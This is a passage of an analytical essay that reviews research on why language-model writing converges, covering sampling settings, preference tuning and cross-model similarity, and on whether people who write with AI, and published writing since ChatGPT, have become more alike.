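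That answers the charge of unoriginality, but Hoel's point about autocomplete weakens the 99 per cent figure. If a writer's habits supply much of her wording, she gives up fewer real decisions by prompting than that figure implies. Sharma and colleagues found that student essays scored lower than news articles on their measure, which suggests that much ordinary writing adds little to what a model would have produced. Still, a writer's habits come from her own reading and conversation, while a model's defaults are the same for everyone who uses it.

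## Why language models write alike

Chiang's third premise, that generated texts are bland and alike, depends on how narrow a model's defaults are and on whether different companies' models share them.

### Four kinds of sameness

Researchers have looked for sameness in four places:

- within one text, where the same phrases, rhythms or kinds of scene keep coming back;
- across one model's answers to one prompt, where a thousand people ask for a story and get nearly the same one;
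- across models from different companies, where switching chatbots makes little difference;
- between model and human prose, where the question is how closely generated text resembles what people write.

A model can vary its sentences within each story and still tell everyone the same story, and someone who reads only one won't notice. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Echoes in AI* that this explains why some studies found generated stories as creative as human ones and others found them banal.

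### How a range of answers narrows

After its first stage of training, a model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in human text. Suppose that 60 per cent of human stories about a lost dog end with the dog's return, 30 per cent with a new owner keeping it, and 10 per cent with the dog staying lost. A model that learned these proportions perfectly and sampled from them faithfully would pick one of the three endings for each story rather than average them, so its endings would be as varied as those of the human writers.

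Most programs don't follow the model's probabilities exactly when they sample. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely options even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Another setting, top-p, drops the least likely options. At 0.9, it keeps the smallest group of options whose probabilities add up to at least 90 per cent. Both settings reduce nonsense, which tends to be improbable, but they also suppress good ideas that are unusual.

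Preference tuning narrows the range further. People who compare a model's answers tend to favour familiar text over novel text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. If they even slightly prefer the ending in which the dog returns, a model that only maximises its score will write that ending every time. Developers therefore penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. In the usual mathematical form, tuning then multiplies each option's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the factor is six for the dog's return and one for the other two endings, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 90%, 7.5% and 2.5% after rescaling.

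| How the model picks an ending | Dog returns | New owner keeps it | Dog stays lost | Chance that two stories end alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples faithfully | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 56% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| After preference tuning | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 82% |
| Always takes the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Real models apply the sampling settings word by word, but the effect is similar and compounds over successive choices. If a story contains five separate choices like this one, a faithful sampler picks the most common option all five times in about 8 per cent of its stories, compared with 59 per cent for the tuned model.

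The most likely reason different companies' models write alike is that the companies train them on much of the same web text, and perhaps on some of the same preference data or on one another's output. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish their training data.

A tuned language model tends towards the single most favoured option, so "average" describes its writing only loosely. Statisticians would call that option a mode, and researchers call the loss of the others mode collapse. The option that raters favour may not be the one that writers use most.

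### What tuning does to stories

The best evidence on tuning comes from OLMo, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions saved during training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of OLMo 32B the openings of human stories, including 3,023 from The New Yorker, and compared the continuations with the originals. Before tuning, the style of the New Yorker continuations varied about six times as much from story to story as the human text did. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, cut that variation to 0.84 of the human level, and preference tuning cut it to about half.

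The full tuning process also cut the share of the model's sentences that expressed conflict from about 47 per cent to 7.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the human stories. Within each story, the topic also shifted more evenly from sentence to sentence than in human writing. Stories from The New Yorker differ sharply in style from self-published ones, but the tuned model continued both in almost the same style.

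Part of the first drop may come from the prompts, because the untuned model received only the story's opening while the others also received an instruction to continue it. This difference does not affect the later drop, from 0.84 to about half. The untuned model's stories were varied but also erratic, so they are not an ideal standard. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the tuned stories felt flatter.

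Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found a similar loss in simpler tasks. They took five pairs of small open models, with one model in each pair preference-tuned, and had each model stand in for 150 different people and say which colour it associated with each of 199 words. No model matched the differences between individuals seen among human participants, and the tuned models generally did as well as their untuned partners or worse. In a second task, judging which animals or politicians resemble one another, only a few untuned models reached the human level. The models were small and the tasks weren't writing, so this supports the mechanism more than it supports Chiang's remarks about blandness.

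Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, using five slightly different wordings. Eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", turned up in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and more than half of Claude's had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

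"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so the models are not simply averaging the novels people write. The stock words were also rare in the web text on which OLMo trained. Hamilton and Mimno found them more often in OLMo's tuning data, but only about 4 per cent of the stories there contained any. The share was 3 per cent in the supervised examples and 8 per cent in the preference data. They suspect, but haven't tested, that tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult material that fill many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper.

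### Comparing different companies' models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known test of whether models from different companies write alike. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They then compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller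 group compared it to a weaver.

These figures look high next to the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and tone. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which is about where the range that Jiang and colleagues reported across models starts. Jiang and colleagues' results still show some convergence, since their pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

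People have called time a river since Heraclitus, so their answers might also be alike, but neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left out the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman sends the man down the second street on the left, and 16 mention a bakery. In tests with 100 other human stories and plot summaries, the models' continuations seldom repeated the human plots. But plots by Meta's LLaMA-3 reappeared in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in LLaMA-3's own. This is good evidence that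 models from different companies write alike. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with people, because nobody asked a hundred people to finish the Kafka story, and many of them might also have had the policeman send the man left.

Models differ from people more in style than in ideas. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study by Reinhart and colleagues, who had six models continue human texts for 500 words and counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. Tuned models used present participle clauses, such as "smiling, she closed the door", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than a hundred times as often as people did. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models remove 31 to 56 per cent of the pronouns from a person's essay even when researchers ask for minimal edits.

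Yet a program that had to attribute each text to one of the six models or to a person was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews that six models wrote in imitation of particular authors still fell into separate groups by model. So a reader who changes chatbots will probably notice a different style but get much the same plot.

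### Do newer models vary more?

Two 2026 studies that included newer models found no sign of improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study, and 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time involved a river. The 15 models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so the average could hide a small improvement in the newest.

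Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared models with people, which the metaphor studies did not do. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories in response to prompts, chose pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, and had ten models write to the same prompts. For each story, they then asked which of two others had the closer plot. For most of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's own second story was closer 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When a person had written the first story, another person's story was closer only 30.8 per cent of the time, and a model's story was closer the rest of the time.

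Human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to each other. This is also true of the middle of a scattered group. The point halfway between 0 and 10 is five away from each, while they are ten apart. So Chiang's "average" describes the plots of leading models rather well, though not their lighthouse keepers. The effect disappeared with the small OLMo models because their stories were too unlike human ones to be near any middle. On this evidence, scale and tuning have made models better at writing the typical story without widening their range.

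The human stories were short and came from one forum. Software did most of the judging, although it agreed with human judges 82 per cent of the time.

### Is AI prose didactic by nature?

In his Atlantic essay *Why AI Can Never Replace Human Ingenuity*, the critic Adam Kirsch (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond phrasing. He asked ChatGPT for a story about the triumph of evil and got one about a city whose people let the keeper of a magic clock take away their freedom. When it retold the story in a more literary style and then in a Regency one, the prose changed but the lesson stayed the same. Simple requests produced stories about a frog who solves a mystery by listening to everyone and a lighthouse keeper who refuses a reward because helping others is reward enough. Kirsch concludes that the model will write edifying stories whatever the prompt. He thinks a great writer draws on an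 experience of reality that language can't exhaust, while for a model it is "conventions all the way down".

Kirsch's observation is probably right. Li and colleagues cite work by Russell and others, who found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots. His explanation, that models moralise because they reproduce patterns in existing text, is weaker. The untuned OLMo learned from the same text as its tuned successors, yet it wrote far more conflict than people do. Li and colleagues measured emotion, not morals, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that much of the niceness comes from companies and their raters during tuning. Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT's description of its own style, but this is weak evidence because the model generates such descriptions the same way it generates any other text.

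If the moralising came from tuning, prompting or training the model differently ought to reduce it. Thennal and Hatzel found that raising the temperature, which makes output more random, made stories from the supervised version of OLMo noticeably more varied but barely affected those from the preference-tuned versions. Showing models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible helped only a little.

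Schaeffer and colleagues had somewhat more success with rewording the prompt. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea accounted for about 35 per cent of the metaphors that could be classified, down from 48 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise.

Another method, verbalised sampling, asks a model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, and then draws one according to those probabilities. When a model writes a list, its earlier entries are part of its input, which isn't the case when it answers five people separately. Any gain in variety may come entirely from this difference, because in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for every answer.

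The approach can nearly eliminate the problem, at least for characters' names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models. Without any intervention, two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time. Banning the stock names led the models to overuse other names. The rate fell to 0.4 per cent when the model wrote the story with blanks for the names, proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and picked among them using a running count of names already used. A moral is harder to separate from the story than a name, and nobody has yet shown that the same method can produce a story without one.

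The effect of further training is a stronger challenge to Kirsch. *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* (Cooperman, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on the complete works of well-known authors. Two-thirds of the writers with graduate training who compared the results preferred the models' imitations to those written by their peers. Since training on one novelist's work can change a model's style that much, any didactic tendency it has by default isn't inherent.

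Imitating an author doesn't restore variety by itself, because people who pick the same novelist will get similar texts. A model trained on each user's own letters would do better, since its defaults would differ from person to person. But it might also tie people more closely to the way they already write. Describing the person in a prompt is a poor substitute. Murthy and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person added less variety than putting an irrelevant or scrambled sentence before the question.

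Developers have their own reason to want more variety, since a model that keeps trying the same solution to a maths or coding problem learns little from its attempts. *PRISM* (2026) presents a training method meant to keep a model trying several approaches. More varied proofs may not lead to more varied stories, though, if raters still prefer familiar ones.

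## What experiments show about people who write with AI

A language model on its own tends to produce similar text each time, but many people who use one reject its suggestions, rewrite its sentences and add their own ideas. Controlled experiments can show how much of that similarity remains after people make these changes by comparing people who write with AI to people who do the same task without it.

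### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers to write opinion essays of around 300 words on topics such as what students should learn at school. Each person wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT, but not this version of GPT-3, to human preferences. Writers could press Tab to see five continuations, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all. Writers accepted a suggestion about 70 per cent of the time, and roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays came from the model.

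Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its key points and scored how much those points overlapped between essays on the same topic, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike, although GPT-3 supplied just as much text. This fits the pattern in OLMo. The words people typed themselves were no more alike than when people wrote without AI, so the extra similarity came from the passages they accepted.

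People's texts can converge when the model supplies only an idea, not just when they keep its sentences. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

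Writers who could request five ideas from AI got ratings 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, meaning how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Nearly all of the gain went to people who had scored low on a creativity test that asked them to list ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. Their stories were rated up to 26.6 per cent better written. The writers didn't notice the improvement, since those with ideas rated their own stories no higher than those without.

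The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one idea and 0.72 for those offered five. These increases were about a tenth of the normal range, since the stories people wrote alone spanned 8.1 points from the least typical to the most typical.

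In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style and saved the Americans more effort, probably because the model's defaults were already closer to how the Americans wrote. If so, Chiang's "average" of other writers' choices is weighted towards some writers, and the people furthest from it must either lose more of their own style or spend more time correcting the suggestions.

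### How large the effect is

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. A shorter conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), found that using AI made people's output more similar by an average of 0.334 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen text written with AI would have a higher similarity score than one written without it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect.

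*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), an earlier pooled analysis, found a much larger loss of diversity of 0.863 standard deviations, or about 73 per cent by the same calculation. That estimate came from only six experiments in four studies, and its margin of error ran from 0.398 to 1.328. The newer figure is just below that range, but it deserves more weight because it draws on many more studies and because de Rooij and Biskjaer checked that a bias towards publishing positive results did not explain it.

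The effect varies by task. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the analysis, it is strongest when people propose solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most of the studies involved text-based tools, so the result may not apply to music, for example. Despite the title's emphasis on real-world evidence, only a small group of studies looked outside the laboratory, comparing essays and artworks made before and after AI tools became common.

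De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect too subtle to notice in one text may matter once very many people use similar systems. Wider use would reduce the number of people writing without a model, who are the main source of unusual texts, though it wouldn't make any two assisted texts more alike than they were in the experiments.

### Heavy users and light users

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes two experiments on how writing with AI changes a text. In the first, 100 people in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among those allowed to use it, 27 had the model generate a large part of the essay. The other 28 used it to generate less than 40 per cent of the text, and 12 of these refused to let it write any.

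Heavy users of AI took a neutral position in their essays 68.9 per cent more often than people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 unassisted essays had been neutral, about 51 in every 100 essays by heavy users would have been. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew on personal experience. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone and reported struggling just as much to write them.

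An important weakness of those results is that participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness might be more likely both to have the model write the essay and to write a neutral one without it. Comparing the 27 heavy users with the 45 people who had no AI can't separate that tendency from the model's influence, but comparing all 55 people who had access with those 45 could. If the light users took neutral positions as often as the control group did, the increase across all 55 would be about 34 per cent, half the published figure.

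Because the researchers assigned access at random, the 55 people allowed to use AI should have resembled the other 45 to begin with. If the least opinionated or least original of the 55 had become the heavy users, the remaining 28 light users should have been more distinctive than the control group. Instead, the light users' essays spread across the same range of meanings as the unassisted ones, and the two groups gave similar ratings for creativity and voice. This makes it less likely that the kind of person who chose heavy use explains the whole difference. But 28 people is a small group, and the comparison of their essays rests mostly on a two-dimensional plot of embeddings.

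The light users' results also show that access to a chatbot doesn't by itself make people's writing more alike. They used the model to look things up or for writing advice, and their essays were as varied as those of people without a chatbot.

### Asking only for corrections

In the second experiment, the researchers chose the AI's instructions themselves, so the writers' preferences could not affect the comparison. They started from 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay by hand after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from improving the essay generally to correcting only the grammar, to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

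The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space where no student's essay had been. The models' versions had about 37 to 54 per cent more positive sentiment and 24 to 38 per cent more negative sentiment, whereas the students' revisions typically changed either by less than 5 per cent. GPT-5 mini changed the vocabulary most, nearly three times as much as the students did, and Claude Haiku distorted the meaning least.

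Even requests to correct only grammar led to changes in meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

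If a model asked only for corrections also changes the argument in ways the writer may not notice, she keeps her own choices only if she checks the edits line by line. This is a serious problem because asking only for corrections looks like the safest way to use a model.

It is less clear how often the models changed what an essay argued. The researchers give examples of reversed or softened conclusions but don't count them. The distance between two embeddings reflects style as well as meaning, so an essay's embedding will shift when the essay loses its first-person stories, even if its conclusion stays the same. The researchers also used the models' output unchanged, while a student who saw her reason reversed might have rejected the edit. All three models were the smaller, cheaper versions their companies offer, and larger ones may follow a narrow instruction more faithfully.

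### Paying people to be original

Many of these experiments gave participants little reason to write anything distinctive. Doshi and Hauser, for instance, did not pay writers more for a better story. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether money would change the result. They had 200 people write a short story and another 400 write a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use GPT-5 mini at least once but could otherwise use it as they wished, and the rest wrote alone. Half of the writers could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and the other half for meeting a standard of technical quality.

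More than four in five participants with AI asked it for at least one complete draft, and those drafts were very similar to one another. Many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. Few people submitted a draft unedited, and editing removed much of the similarity. The first drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the submitted texts, as measured by embeddings. The submitted texts written with AI were still significantly more alike than those written without it on 19 of 28 tests.

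In the pitch experiment, people rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts than people rewarded for quality on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller story experiment, the difference was mostly in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant. The originality reward did not restore the variety of people writing alone in either experiment. Texts by people rewarded for originality scored slightly lower on technical quality, but among pitches with equal scores, theirs were still more varied.

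Most of the extra variety seems to have come from people's own editing. Participants rewarded for originality kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. In the story experiment they spent up to 50 per cent longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. In the pitch experiment they put little extra effort into prompting, and variety rose much more. People who kept little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people working alone, but this comparison was not randomised because, as in the essay experiment, people chose how much to keep.

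In a laboratory experiment, Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian found that incentive schemes had limited effects on both people's performance and how they used AI. Asking the model for an idea improved performance mainly because people who did so went on to use more of the model's wording. The researchers measured performance on the task, so their results don't contradict the finding about variety in the pitches, but they are a reason not to assume that any reward will make people use AI more carefully.

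### Where in the process the person works

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed each story along a chain of contributors, with a different one for each stage of writing. One planned the story, the next drafted it, and two rounds of review and revision followed. In some chains people did every stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo did. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity between stories written to the same prompt, was 0.53 for the all-human chains and 0.19 for the all-AI chains. Judges nevertheless rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the human stories.

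For one prompt, two of the AI chains independently wrote a story about a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Given the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI joyfully becoming conscious, and another wrote about scientists who dread that it will.

The researchers then gave people one job in an otherwise automated chain. Their results for the finished stories were:

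| The person's job | What the model does | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the story | Writes, reviews and revises it | 0.36 |
| Writes the first draft | Plans the story, then reviews and revises it | 0.28 |
| Reviews each draft | Plans, writes and revises the story | 0.21 |
| Revises each draft, including the last | Plans, writes and reviews the story | 0.40 |

Human reviews added almost no variety to the stories because the model mostly didn't follow the suggestions. Human drafts were varied, but the model's revisions removed much of that variety. More of it remained when a person wrote the plan, and the most remained when a person made the final revision, because no model changed the story afterwards. When revising, people often removed or transformed parts of the plot, while the model mainly paraphrased the text or added detail.

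Li, Hu and colleagues recommend that humans do the planning, because they think a human's final revision raises diversity but lowers creativity. The stories that people revised had the lowest average rating, 4.54, but the four arrangements didn't differ reliably in creativity after correction for multiple comparisons. The case for planning over revising is therefore weaker than they suggest.

The planning result mildly challenges Chiang's emphasis on sentences. When people wrote a plan of at least 60 words and the model wrote every sentence of the story, the stories recovered roughly half of the variety lost in the all-AI chains. But embeddings probably capture differences in plot more easily than differences in prose, so we can't infer much from this result about whether the sentences of the planned stories were any less alike.

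### More than one assistant

Consulting several sources might help if texts converge because everyone consults the same one. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write two essays, with five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some received short comments from either ChatGPT or Claude, and some received comments from both, with each model assigned a different role. For an argument, for example, one model raised objections while the other checked logic and evidence.

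One assistant raised the average similarity of the essays' ideas slightly, from 0.735 without AI to 0.748, even though it gave only comments of up to 50 words. With two assistants the average was 0.737, but the difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant. The two assistants also had special roles and the single assistant did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of adding an assistant. Two models with no instructions, trained on much the same text, might well have offered the same advice. Both arrangements improved the essays' quality scores, but the people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

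The instructions given to an AI may matter more than the choice of model. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 story plots through ten contrasting AI personas. The stories people wrote from these plots were as diverse as those written without AI. This suggests that AI-assisted stories resemble each other because everyone gets the same default, which a company could change. In this experiment, though, the researchers designed the personas and distributed the plots. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for an idea gets the default unless they ask for something else.

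### What the measurements miss

A similarity score depends on what it compares. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, editing made the wording of the assisted stories about as varied as that of the unassisted ones, but the assisted stories were still more alike when compared using embeddings. Li, Hu and colleagues found that the diversity score of their all-AI stories rose slightly with each revision, probably because the model had reworded the same plots. A single score can therefore hide similarities between stories or make reworded plots look like new ideas.

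Researchers are also finding it harder to recruit people who write without AI as a comparison group. Kumar and colleagues recruited 419 people but could use the essays of only 247, a loss they attributed largely to automated respondents. Li, Hu and colleagues discarded 40 of 467 stories, some because several supposedly unconnected participants had submitted the same story about a dragon and a world without pain. Any machine-written texts that end up in the unassisted group would make its writing look more uniform than it is and the effect of AI look smaller.

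The quality ratings also don't capture how similar the stories were to one another. Doshi and Hauser's raters each read six randomly chosen stories, so they had no reason to notice that hundreds of others resembled them. Readers who judge a few texts one at a time will tend to reward a competent version of a familiar story. A magazine editor who receives two hundred submissions in a month might like the first story about a lighthouse keeper but be tired of them by the tenth.

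Most participants in these experiments don't write for a living. Padmakumar and He's freelancers had writing or copyediting experience, but other experiments mainly recruited members of the public who do paid tasks online. Practised writers may benefit less from AI, as the highest scorers on Doshi and Hauser's creativity test did. None of these experiments settles whether experts' texts also converge less.

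The texts are also short, mostly from about a hundred words to a few hundred, and people wrote them in minutes. A novelist's decisions in chapter twenty depend on chapter three. Over a year, she may move further from a model's first suggestion than anyone could in a twenty-minute session, but she may also accept many small suggestions that add up.

Repeated use of AI could also raise or lower people's expectations for writing. De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs that people's ideas stay more alike on later tasks done without AI, but only a few studies had tested this. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people with more experience of AI kept more of its text, and their writing was no more distinctive than that of people with less experience. Experience may teach people to trust the model, or people who are happy to rely on it may use it more. Researchers would have to follow the same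 writers for months to find out which explanation is right.

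## Has published writing become more alike?

Experiments show that people who let a model write for them produce similar texts, but they can't show how much this has changed published writing. Many writers use a chatbot lightly or not at all, and editors revise much of the text before readers see it. Researchers have therefore compared large collections of writing from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most have found more of the words that chatbots use unusually often, and some have found a narrower range of styles. Few have measured whether the content has also become more alike.

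### The range of styles

The most direct evidence comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in its final form in August 2026. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them.

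They measured the complexity of each text in five ways: how likely two words picked at random are to be the same, how unpredictable its word choices are, what proportion of its words are distinct, how many words it uses only once, and how far apart grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, are on average. For each month, they calculated how widely the texts varied on each measure and averaged the five results.

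Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If five texts score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 for complexity, their mean is 5 and their variance is 4. If they score 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the mean is still 5 but the variance is 0.4. A fall in variance therefore means that texts have become more alike in complexity, though not necessarily in plot or argument, since a love story and a ghost story can be equally complex.

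To look for a change at ChatGPT's release, Sourati and colleagues fitted a line to each source's monthly variance and let it jump and change slope at that date. This is called a shock analysis:

variance = starting level + *a* × time + *b* (only after the release) + *c* × time since the release

Here *a* is the earlier trend, *b* is any sudden jump, and *c* is the change in the trend afterwards.

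| Source | Period | Variance before the release | Jump at the release | Variance afterwards | Does earlier AI use help predict variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | January 2018 to November 2024 | No clear trend | None | Falling | Yes |
| Patch local news | January 2018 to November 2023 | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling | No |
| arXiv abstracts | January 2018 to November 2024 | Already falling | None | Falling faster | Yes |

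The downward turn after the release appears in all three sources. It is least certain for Patch, where the data cover only the first twelve months and the result barely reaches statistical significance. On arXiv the decline became nearly three times as steep, but abstracts had been growing more alike for years before ChatGPT, and whatever caused that may have grown stronger on its own.

Only Patch shows a sudden drop at ChatGPT's release. That drop is hard to attribute to AI because few local reporters are likely to have started using ChatGPT within weeks. A change around then in who wrote for Patch, or in how its editors worked, would produce the same pattern.

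### Does AI use predict the change?

Sourati and colleagues also estimated how much of each month's writing came from AI, using Binoculars, a detector that flags texts a language model can predict unusually easily. They then ran a Granger test, which compares two forecasts of each month's variance, one based on past variance alone and one that also includes past AI use. If including AI use improves the forecast by more than chance would explain, economists say that AI use "Granger-causes" the variance.

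The term is misleading because a third factor could cause both the rise in flagged stories and the fall in variance. Suppose a forum attracts newcomers who write conventional stories, and nobody there uses AI. The detector might still flag more stories because conventional prose is predictable, and variance might fall because the newcomers write alike.

Past AI use improved the forecasts for arXiv, using the previous five months, and for Reddit, using the previous twenty. It didn't improve them for Patch, but that test could easily have missed a real effect. It included twenty earlier months of both series but had only 71 months of data, which left eight degrees of freedom, or spare data points. Sourati and colleagues suggest that newsroom editing may have shielded Patch from AI, although they chose Patch partly because its articles are less regulated than those of larger outlets. The Reddit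 test is also fragile, because most of its 83 months came before ChatGPT, when the detector's flags were probably mostly false alarms.

### What happens when a model rewrites everything

The rewriting experiment avoids these problems because it compares each text with its AI-rewritten version. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The prompts asked for ordinary help, such as rephrasing a text or correcting its grammar. One story describes a prisoner strapped to a chair who can still turn from side to side. When the prompt asked for academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

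Rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, according to the study's summary of its significant results. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of two main prompts, three models and two sources. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of arXiv abstracts, variance rose by 23 per cent, though the increase was just short of significance. In another test, GPT-3.5 left the variance of a collection of student essays almost unchanged when it rephrased them or corrected their grammar.

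These percentages don't apply directly to a forum where only some people use AI. Suppose AI-assisted stories have 30 per cent less variance in complexity than other stories but are, on average, one standard deviation more complex. If a fifth of the writers used AI, the forum's overall variance would rise by about 10 per cent, because the two groups have different averages. It would fall below its original level only if more than 70 per cent of writers used AI. Average complexity rose in all three sources after ChatGPT's release, so the decline in variance may understate how alike the AI-assisted texts are.

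### Did the models keep the meaning?

Sourati and colleagues concluded that the models changed the style of the texts but kept their meaning, because 87 per cent of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. This seems to conflict with *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, which found that even grammar corrections sometimes reversed a claim in a student's essay. The studies used different texts, prompts and measures, which explains most of the conflict.

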